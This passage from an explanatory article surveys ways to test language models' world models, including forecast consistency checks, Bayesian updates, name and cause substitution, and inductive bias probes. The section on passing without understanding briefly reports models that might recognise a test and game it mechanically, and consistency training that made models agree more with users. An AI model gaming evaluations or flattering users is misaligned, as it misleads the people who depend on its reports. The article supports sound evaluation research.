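The example scores 0.011, which is what the bettor earns by moving the three prices to about 53%, 65% and 35%, which agree with each other. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if it scores 0.01 or more, so the example only just fails. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores roughly 0.01. The same error scores higher when a probability is near 0% or 100%. Giving 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite also misses a total of 100% by ten points, but it scores 0.057.

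### Which checks models failed

Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that GPT-4o had written from news articles. GPT-4o then combined these into linked sets. The researchers had a language model score how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid absurd combinations such as a company's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. They also rejected sets with faulty logic, such as a "negation" that wasn't the exact opposite of the original. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each of ten checks.

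The table shows eight of the checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The correlations cover all the forecasters, and a positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores once the events resolved.

| Check | Failures, site questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
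| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies the other | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "And" | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "Or" | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "And" and "or" together | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A with and without B | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The model failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase checks, which require no knowledge of the events. Its failure rates are now out of date, but the correlations between check results and accuracy are still interesting. The conditional check predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.78, and a longer version with three events reached 0.75. Perhaps this is because a conditional question makes the forecaster consider how one event affects another.

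These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, though, and several were the same model with two different prompts. General capability may also explain part of the correlations. Error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Average guaranteed profit across all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

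### Newer models

On Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found far fewer contradictions. When exactly one of several outcomes could happen, every model's probabilities added up to about 100% for more than 99% of events. They also tested nested outcomes, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 and above $220,000, where the second can't be more likely than the first. Models scored from 0.901 to 0.999 out of 1 for keeping such probabilities in a possible order, and GPT-5 scored highest.

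However, each model saw all the outcomes of an event in one prompt, along with market prices that were already roughly consistent. The result shows that models can keep a list of numbers in order, but it is much weaker evidence that their answers would agree if given separately.

Yang and colleagues also gave five models shorter, longer and rewritten versions of the prompt for 100 events. No model's average Brier score changed by more than about 0.01, although individual forecasts could have changed more and averaged out. In the same experiment, they asked for the probability of "no" as well as "yes" and combined the two answers. This improved calibration for four of the five models. Combining the answers changes nothing when they add up to 100%, so those four models must sometimes have given answers that didn't.

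In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a share's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They then asked 14 questions, in separate sessions, about the range in which the next day's return would fall. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small loss and 38.33% to a small gain, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to one or the other. Moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 percentage points would remove the conflict. The same figure, written as 0.011, is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked for someone betting against the forecasts.

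Average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.91, but some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The most consistent model was older than several of the others, so consistency doesn't simply follow from being newer or more capable.

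When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. Prophet Arena's good results may therefore be largely due to its format. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the answers less consistent, and some remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Randomness explains little of this model's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers were identical when the researchers repeated a question.

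### Forecasts that change over time

Today's forecast must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow already has a reason to raise it today.

Consistent forecasts can still drift in one direction if an evaluator looks at only some of the outcomes. Suppose a volcano has an independent 10% chance of erupting in each of the next three months. The chance of at least one eruption in that period is 27.1%. A quiet first month lowers it to 19%, and an eruption raises it to 100%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 100% = 27.1%, which matches the original forecast. An evaluator who looked only at volcanoes that hadn't erupted would see the forecasts fall month after month and might wrongly call this an error.

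*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the principle into a test. The evaluator records a model's forecasts before and after it updates them, and checks whether the first forecast predicts the direction of the change, which it shouldn't. If high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is probably reinforcing its initial view. Random noise can hide this pattern, because a first forecast that is too high by chance will tend to come down on the next attempt. Averaging several first forecasts would reduce the problem.

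Bayes' rule goes further and gives the correct size of each update:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the event will happen) / P(evidence if it won't)

An evaluator can ask a model for a forecast, the probability of some new evidence if the event will happen and if it won't, and an updated forecast, then check whether the update follows from the other numbers. For example, a 20% forecast means odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't changes the odds to 3 to 4, so the updated forecast should be about 43%.

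Tests of this kind have given mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared belief updates by models from five families with the updates Bayes' rule required. The two correlated more strongly for larger and more capable models. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose updates were always twice as large as they should be would get a perfect score. This matters because models in Lee and colleagues' simulated games usually updated in the right direction but often by the wrong amount.

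*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and a Claude model. Both models' final judgments were close to what their own earlier answers implied, although the differences were statistically significant. In another experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability if the hypothesis was false. Bayes' rule then gives 100% whatever the starting probability, so a model can match that result without weighing the evidence.

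*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether a model's updates were consistent with its own beliefs and whether they reached an independently known correct answer. It found that models generally violate Bayes' rule. This is compatible with the other two results, because larger models can come closer to the rule than small ones and still violate it, and decisive evidence is easier to handle than weak evidence.

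The test is harder to run on real news. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that can update by Bayes' rule, with a language model judging how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen. These judgments are only proxies for true probabilities, and they have to take into account everything the agent has already read, or it will count the same news twice. If an update on real news breaks Bayes' rule, the error may be in these judgments rather than in the update.

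### Ways to pass without understanding

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, as well as the check with and without B. This strategy fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It scores 0.069 on that check, about seven times the failure line. An evaluator should therefore use many kinds of check.

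Developers can also improve a model's consistency score directly. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini about an event and its opposite, then combined the two answers into a compromise forecast. After four rounds on the news questions, negation failures fell from 43% to 9%, but conditional failures rose from 88% to 96% and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Doing the same with paraphrases improved the Brier score to 0.175, but overall the researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy.

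Training a model to be consistent has similar risks. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proposes that a model understands a set of terms to the degree that no bettor can profit from its answers about them. The experiments used factual statements instead of forecasts. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer correctly, with a penalty equal to the profit an ideal bettor could make. The typical guaranteed profit from betting on a statement and its negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on correct answers alone. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers stopped tracking the truth. Some were all close to 50%, and others were confident and consistent but unrelated to the facts.

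With a further penalty for inaccurate probabilities, eight of ten new runs avoided collapse. Accuracy on unseen facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% without the bettor, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training for consistency therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't noticeably improve it either. The lack of improvement is a problem for Dragonevskiy's definition, at least if understanding requires tracking what determines the outcome. Dragonevskiy accepts that consistency is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

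*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models for consistency much more widely, because ordinary training scores each answer separately and can't detect a contradiction between two of them. It also recommends keeping an accuracy term to prevent trivial solutions, and cites experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with the user. If a developer has trained a model this way, the evaluator should test it on logical relations that the training left out.

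A model may also recognise the test. It could learn, for example, to multiply two probabilities whenever a question begins "Will both of the following occur". Evaluators can make the test harder to recognise by writing combined questions in ordinary language and mixing them with unrelated ones.

### What a contradiction shows

A clear contradiction between related forecasts is more informative than agreement, because it means something other than the event influenced at least one of the answers.

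Related forecasts can disagree because of rounding, badly written questions or noise, so an evaluator has to rule these out first. Even a forecaster with an excellent world model would contradict itself slightly if it estimated each probability from a separate batch of simulations. Paleka and colleagues' second measure allows for the noise expected from 400 simulations per forecast. By that measure, o1-mini still failed 61% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

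Dragonevskiy explains how a model could give inconsistent forecasts without being ignorant. Suppose half of its training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a 70% probability in one style and 30% in the other. It has learned who is probably writing, which helps it predict text but is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. In line with this, a model with 7 billion parameters was nearly consistent within a single question format, but a bettor could make an average of 6.4 cents per dollar by exploiting differences between its answers to Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false ones.

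A contradiction between related forecasts is strong evidence that the system doesn't base all its answers on a single model of the event. It is weaker evidence that the system has no such model, because it could have a good one and still answer some questions using shortcuts, as Queloz and Beckmann suggest. Consistency checks also can't show which of two conflicting answers came from the better mechanism.

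## Changing the wording and the causes in a question

An evaluator can learn what a forecast depends on by changing the question one piece at a time. The forecast should stay the same when only the wording changes, and move by the right amount when one cause of the outcome changes.

Suppose the question is whether dockworkers at a port will strike by June 30. According to the background text, their union is negotiating over pay. It can strike only if the talks fail and its members then vote to strike. All the probabilities in this example are invented. The talks have a 50% chance of failing, and if they fail, the members have an 80% chance of voting to strike. The chance of a strike is therefore 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The table compares a forecaster that works this out with one that reacts to the wording.

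| Version of the question | Forecast from causes | Forecast from wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 40% |
| The port and the union have other names | 40% | 25% |
| "Walk out" replaces "strike" | 40% | 30% |
| A better pay offer cuts the chance of failed talks to 10% | 8% | 40% |
| A court bans strikes at the port until August | About 1% | 55% |

The forecaster that reacts to wording raises its forecast after the court's ban because the text now mentions strikes more often. A test that changed only the names would also catch this forecaster, but not one that always answers 40%.

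Even changing a name can remove information that matters to the forecast. If the port in a question is famous for its strikes, a well-informed forecaster should use that fact, but cannot once the name is changed. The test is fair only if the text itself contains everything the forecast depends on.

When an evaluator changes the causes in a question, it is hard to know how far the forecast should move. In a simulated world, the evaluator can find out by replaying events with the change, but events at a real port can't be replayed. The evaluator can still use changes that almost settle the question, such as the ban, or changes whose effects can be ranked. For example, a small improvement in the pay offer should lower the forecast less than a large one.

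### Replacing familiar names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the meaningful names in questions about cause and effect with placeholders. Most of their analysis uses CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions generated from causal graphs (diagrams of which variables affect which). One question gives the probability that an alarm rings as 66% for people who drink coffee and 42% for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring.

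A program looks up the name of each variable in CLadder's records and replaces it throughout the question, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2. The numbers, the causal graph and the correct answer stay the same. A model that reasons from the graph and the numbers should therefore do equally well on both versions.

Yu and Zhou tested five small and nine large models, but none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also used two multiple-choice benchmarks: CRASS, which asks what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE, which asks for the more likely cause or effect. Neither benchmark has causal graphs, so the program replaced every noun.

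| Questions | Models | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, effects of interventions | Small | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| CLadder, effects of interventions | Large | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | Small | 74.8% | 47.8% |
| CRASS | Large | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | Small | 68.3% | 57.2% |
| e-CARE | Large | 81.1% | 63.0% |

On CLadder, the small models' accuracy fell most, by 10.7 points, on questions about whether one thing raises or lowers the chance of another. It fell by 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 points for stories about smoking, but rose for stories about water. Yu and Zhou infer that the models relied on links between familiar words, such as "smoking" and "cancer", rather than on the probabilities in the question.

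They also point out that placeholders made no difference to accuracy on questions about simple correlations, or on a part of CLadder that uses made-up words. But the models already scored close to chance on both, so accuracy had little room to fall. The low accuracy on made-up words is better evidence for their view, because those questions never contained familiar names and a faulty replacement can't explain the result.

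The models may still have been able to do the task. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on the CLadder questions, although about a fifth of its answers were unusable. After seeing five solved examples, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64.0% of the originals without examples. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the better mechanism may have been present but had little influence on the answer.

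The larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE are harder to interpret, because nobody can say what would happen if X1 fell on X2 without knowing what X1 and X2 are. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about solar eclipses in which a program had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered labels. The model chose a wrong answer, but replacing the names had removed the facts it needed.

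A physical system makes a fairer test when the answer can be worked out from the measurements. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), Qwen3-32B tried to recover the equations behind 63 systems from numerical data. It recovered only two of them exactly when generic labels replaced the names of the systems and variables. Many of the equations are in textbooks, so a model given the names could recite one from memory. But a scientist would also find it easier to work out an equation after hearing that the data came from a pendulum.

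The effect of names was much smaller in a test of real forecasting. For *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) wrote timelines of five real events, including the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States and a conflict between the US and Iran. They replaced all the names, shifted the dates by up to 180 days and asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, what would happen next. Putting the real names and dates back raised the score for probability forecasts by only one point out of 100 on average. Always answering 50% scores 50, and the best model scored 75.3 on the altered timelines.

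This suggests that the forecasts barely depended on the names. However, the models might have recognised the events without them, just as GPT-4o recognised a furniture company from a transcript with no names or dates. To reduce this risk, the researchers had three language models try to identify each event, and released a timeline only when none could do so confidently. Some individual forecasts could also have changed more than the average, and five events are a small sample.

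Researchers can also avoid familiar wording by writing questions from new text. For *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) made a benchmark from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training cutoffs of the four models they tested. Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on COPA, a benchmark from 2011 or earlier, but 75.8% on the easier set of new questions and 69.2% on the harder set. Llama 2 scored 75.2%, 61.6% and 56.5% on the same three sets. The researchers conclude that these models mostly recalled causal knowledge from training rather than reasoning.

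That conclusion goes too far, because the new questions differ from the old ones in many ways besides their age. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and the harder set includes false causal claims added on purpose. The researchers' statistical check doesn't confirm that the text was new to the models. The two open models assigned higher probabilities to it than to the old benchmarks, which would normally suggest that it was more familiar to them. The publication dates are better evidence that the text was new. But without an old question matched to each new one, we can't tell from the size of the drop how much the models relied on memory. All four models are also long out of date.

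### Changing what causes the outcome

The simplest test of this kind adds one relevant sentence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used short descriptions of everyday scenes, each with a statement that might be true of the scene. For each statement, people had written one extra sentence that made it more likely and another that made it less likely. Jhang asked the models for a probability before and after adding each sentence, in separate sessions. The test covered 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

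In all 15, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The people who wrote the sentences recorded only the direction of the effect, so nobody knows whether 16 points was too little or 29 too much. An evaluator who checks only the direction will miss updates of the wrong size, which were common in Lee and colleagues' simulated games.

A harder change contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that the tower is in Paris.

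In the main test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had to assume that one event causes another, then answer a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Assumption | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding; does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds to stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables; does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
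| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand; does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks; does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Training GPT-4o on 160 examples of such questions raised its accuracy to about 90% when the assumption added something new, but barely helped when the assumption contradicted what the model knew. Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial set of facts. When they introduced contradictory assumptions only at the end of training, the networks learned to repeat whatever the assumption mentioned, even when it was irrelevant. When they included such questions from the start, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. The difficulty seems to come from how a network is trained, rather than from a general inability to combine an assumption with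 what it already knows.

The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are less clear, because the instructions didn't specify how much real-world knowledge still applied. If heavy rain makes deserts expand, perhaps cacti spread with the desert, or perhaps they still rot in wet soil. One version of the prompt also invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. Careful readers could disagree about the cacti, so the question's ambiguity may partly explain accuracy near 50%.

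A model that can't set aside an old fact might keep forecasting as if a dissolved alliance still existed. This failure would matter most when something unprecedented has just happened. An evaluator can test for it with surprising but unambiguous changes, such as moving an election forward by a year.

### Making a change and undoing it

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose double counterfactual consistency, a test that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and last answers should match. In the port example, the forecasts might be 40%, then 1% after the court bans strikes, then 40% once the ban is removed from the question. The third version should say that the ban never happened, since lifting a real ban might leave the dockworkers angrier.

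Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open models on mathematics and programming problems. On school mathematics, most models gave correct answers more often than they gave matching first and last answers. On problems about short computer programs, the reverse was generally true. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised many of the mathematics problems, in which case their accuracy would overstate how well they reason.

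But the models also had to write the changes themselves, and sometimes did that badly. In examples from Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B, the answers didn't match because the model had failed to undo its own change. An evaluator can prevent this by writing all three versions. The comparison could also count two equal numbers as a mismatch if they were written differently. For forecasts, it makes more sense to allow as much variation as appears when the same question is repeated.

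A model can pass this test without understanding anything. All three answers appeared in one piece of text, so a model could copy the first answer into the last. Lin and colleagues saw signs of such copying when they rewarded a small model for matching answers and trained it for too long. Asking each question in a separate session would prevent it. A forecaster that ignores the ban and answers 40% three times would still pass, so the evaluator has to check the middle answer too. The evaluator then again has to know what that answer should be, though for a ban on strikes it is enough to know that it should be much lower.

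### Finding rules in random numbers

An evaluator can also remove the pattern and see whether the model still reports one. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked for the rule in one sentence. Some series followed simple rules, some followed a rule except for one number that was off by one, and some were random.

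All five models explained every series with a constant step between numbers. When one number in such a series was off by one, they gave an acceptable answer 42% of the time on average. On the random series, the average was 27%, ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 to 52% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Otherwise the models offered rules that didn't fit the numbers. Explanations from o3 and o4-mini referred to tarot cards, atomic numbers and telephone codes.

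The models gave false rules partly because the instruction asked them to explain "the regularity", which implied that there was one. When Ishikawa and colleagues added that the model could call a series random, acceptable answers for the random series rose to 78% on average. GPT-4.1 rose from 8% to 83%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 30%. Many of the false rules were therefore attempts to comply with the request, not sincere mistakes. Consistent with this, o3 rejected many of its own answers when it graded all the models' answers.

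The same thing could happen when a prompt asks which trend will determine next month's share price. A forecaster that always finds a trend will be too confident when there is none. A useful control is to shuffle some of the series and tell the model that "no pattern" is an acceptable answer. On the shuffled series, the forecast should fall back to the base rate.

### People make many of the same mistakes

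The strongest objection to these tests is that people often fail them too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes and asked them to choose the more likely of two endings or causes. In one scene, soup is on the stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove. It should get colder, but people and models both tended to choose warmer.

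People were right 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, while Gemma-4-12b, whose errors were most like people's, scored 61%. Changing a single irrelevant word could have a large effect. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people said it would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when it was stew. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors.

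Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They identified heads that responded to a relation that matters, such as north or south, and heads that responded to details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the object to the north was a painting or a mountain. Disabling the heads that responded to irrelevant details made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Disabling the heads that responded to relations reduced this resemblance less than disabling random heads did. The overall result was similar across 15 models.

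Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. On this view, a model's sensitivity to wording doesn't show that it lacks an ability that people have. Language models may still contain genuine world models, they argue, because the study found attention heads that tracked the abstract relations. They also note that people can step back and notice their mistakes.

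The behavioural result is convincing, but the claim about shared mechanisms is weaker. Nobody disabled anything in a human brain, so the evidence that people use the same mechanism is that they make similar errors. The result for the models is also partly unsurprising, because people's accuracy varied with irrelevant details, and a model that has lost track of those details will resemble people less. Some of the human "errors" may also come from sensible reading. Someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove will probably assume that Ali is heating the stew, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention the stove.

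An evaluator who wants to know whether a model understands less than people do should therefore give people the same pairs of questions. Suppose changing the names lowers the model's accuracy by 22 points and people's by 20. Only two points of the drop are then specific to the model, and the test mostly shows that the altered questions are harder. If people's accuracy doesn't fall at all, the model's 22-point drop is strong evidence that it depends on the names.

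How models compare with people matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast. A forecast that jumps when stew replaces coffee in the question is unreliable, even if most people would make the same jump. DeepSeek-R1 also made far fewer of these mistakes than people did, so human performance isn't the upper limit.

### False alarms and how to control for them

A model can fail an altered question for reasons unrelated to its grasp of causes, such as clumsy grammar. In *Caliper*, a question about coffee became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", but the sentence with the probabilities still mentioned people who "drink coffee", so nothing connected X2 to drinking. Qwen2.5-14B answered the original correctly with almost complete confidence, but got this version wrong with 55% confidence.

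Yu and Zhou chose the examples with the largest losses of confidence, so most rewrites may be better than this one. They argue that grammar can't be the main cause because the drop was concentrated in particular topics and types of question. A direct control would be an equally clumsy edit that leaves the important names alone. If accuracy falls just as much, the clumsiness explains the drop. Accuracy can also change even when the edits are tidy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes to separators and label styles shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore measure how much harmless reformatting changes the answers before attributing anything to a change of names.

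Sometimes an edit changes a question's meaning. One of Yu and Zhou's questions asks whether taking all of one's assigned drugs makes freckles more likely. In the altered version, freckles are X3 in the background text but X2 in the question. X2 already stood for the treatment, so the original answer no longer applies. An evaluator can catch such cases by giving the new version to people who haven't seen the original and discarding any question they don't answer as expected. Wang, Bian and colleagues compared their altered timelines with the originals paragraph by paragraph, event by event and as whole stories, and repaired any damage.

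An arithmetic error can look like a failure to understand a cause. If the talks at the port have a 47% chance of failing instead of 50%, and the members an 83% chance of voting to strike instead of 80%, the correct forecast only falls from 40% to 39%. But 0.47 × 0.83 is harder to work out than 0.5 × 0.8, and a model could set up the problem correctly and still get the multiplication wrong. Lin and colleagues describe a small model that went wrong because it concluded that 55 was at least as large as 63. The evaluator can check for arithmetic errors by giving the bare calculation as a separate question, or by letting the model use a calculator and seeing whether the error disappears.

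Finally, a sensible reader may doubt the new information. A forecaster that trusts a report with probability t should give

forecast = t × (forecast if the report is true) + (1 − t) × (forecast if it is false)

If the forecaster thinks a report of the court's ban is 70% likely to be true, the chance of a strike is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. An evaluator who expected 1% might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't grasp what a ban does.

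Jhang's experiment shows that such doubts affect models. Jhang introduced the same sentence with either "you learned" or "someone said". The second wording reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. It also made movements in the wrong direction more common in the set-ups where Jhang compared them. The formula can't explain this, since doubt should only shrink a movement. Researchers can control for doubt by telling the model to treat the change as established fact, and by asking in a separate session how likely it thinks the change is. If the forecast then drops to about 1% under the instruction, the model had understood the ban but doubted the report.

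## Testing whether predictive skill carries over to new tasks

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules gave very accurate positions for the planets but didn't apply to other problems. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them. Newton's laws also explain the path of a cannonball and the tides. Both sets of rules predict where Mars will be next month, so it takes a question about something else, such as the tides, to show which reflects a deeper understanding.

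An evaluator can do something similar with a network that makes one kind of prediction well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave such networks a few examples of a new task that depended on the same underlying facts, then checked how the networks extrapolated from those examples. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa describes Newton's contribution as "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

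### Extending a few examples

A learner's inductive bias is the way it tends to extend a few examples to cases it hasn't seen. Suppose the numbers 2 and 4 get the label "yes" and 3 gets "no". One learner might then label all even numbers "yes", and another only powers of two. Both rules fit the three examples, but they give different labels for 6.

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well when averaged over every rule that could have produced the data, so no inductive bias is best for every task. A world model narrows the possible rules to those that depend on the state of the world. A network that has learned the world model should therefore favour those rules when it has only a few examples of a new task.

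The simplest world that Vafa and colleagues used is a line of up to five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step goes right, goes left or stays. It can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. The network sees only the moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The test, which the researchers call an inductive bias probe, goes as follows:

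1. Train a network on 10 million random legal moves to predict the next move.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further on a small new dataset. Here the dataset is 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of its final position.
4. Have this copy label new sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
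6. Compare the labels that each pair of sequences received.

The network can't have learned the labels in its first training, because they are random, but it may have learned to keep track of the position. If it uses the position for the new task, every copy will give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label, because both end at position 2. Only about half the copies will give "right" and "right, right" the same label, since those end at positions 2 and 3, which share a label about half the time.

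Two scores measure this. R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing states:

R-IB = P(same prediction, given the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. The table shows why an evaluator needs both.

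| What the learner relies on | "Right" and "right, right, left" (same position) | "Right" and "right, right" (different positions) |
|---|---|---|
| The position | Always the same label | The same label about half the time |
| The last move | Often different labels | Always the same label |
| Nothing (it gives every sequence one label) | Always the same label | Always the same label |

The researchers tested five network designs. All did well on a line with two positions and worse as the line got longer. With five positions, the transformer scored lowest, with 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. The LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, did best, with 0.78 and 0.92.

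Every network's favourite next move was legal 100% of the time, but a program that always answered "stay" would do just as well.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained the same five designs on 20 million games, written as lists of the squares played. The networks' top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. Such accuracy is more impressive here than on the line, because players can use each square only once, so no single move is always legal.

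The researchers then ran the probe with whole boards as the states. The transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. Training on 20 million games had therefore made the network no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

The networks seem to have relied on something simpler than the full board, such as the set of legal next moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move gains nothing at that point by telling them apart. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards and found that the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. The other four designs showed the same pattern, as did all five on the line, where positions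 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board. It often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

A network that makes only legal moves throughout a game probably still tracks more than the list of currently legal moves, because boards that allow the same moves now can allow different moves later. It may not use that extra information when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

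Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three meaningful questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer trained on games answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. All five designs did better on all three questions after training on games, so a good deal of what they learned about Othello carried over.

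The paper reports that networks with better probe scores also transferred better to these questions, based on correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). But it prints the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the paper's scores gives almost the same sizes with a minus sign, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. The correlations are strongly influenced by a network of the simplest design, with no Othello training, which was among the least accurate. Its ratio was about 23 because it hardly ever treated different boards alike, while the other ratios were all below 5.

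R-IB alone correlates with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. An evaluator should therefore report the two scores separately, compare them with an untrained network's, and test some useful tasks directly.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta and Leslie, 2025) gives clearer evidence that a good world model helps with later learning. Gupta and Leslie trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and gave some of them extra training to predict the cube's state. The more accurately they could read the cube's state from a network's activations, the more the network gained from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes.

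### From orbits to forces

To repeat the step from Kepler to Newton, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

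The new task was to give the force on a planet, which follows from Newton's law:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

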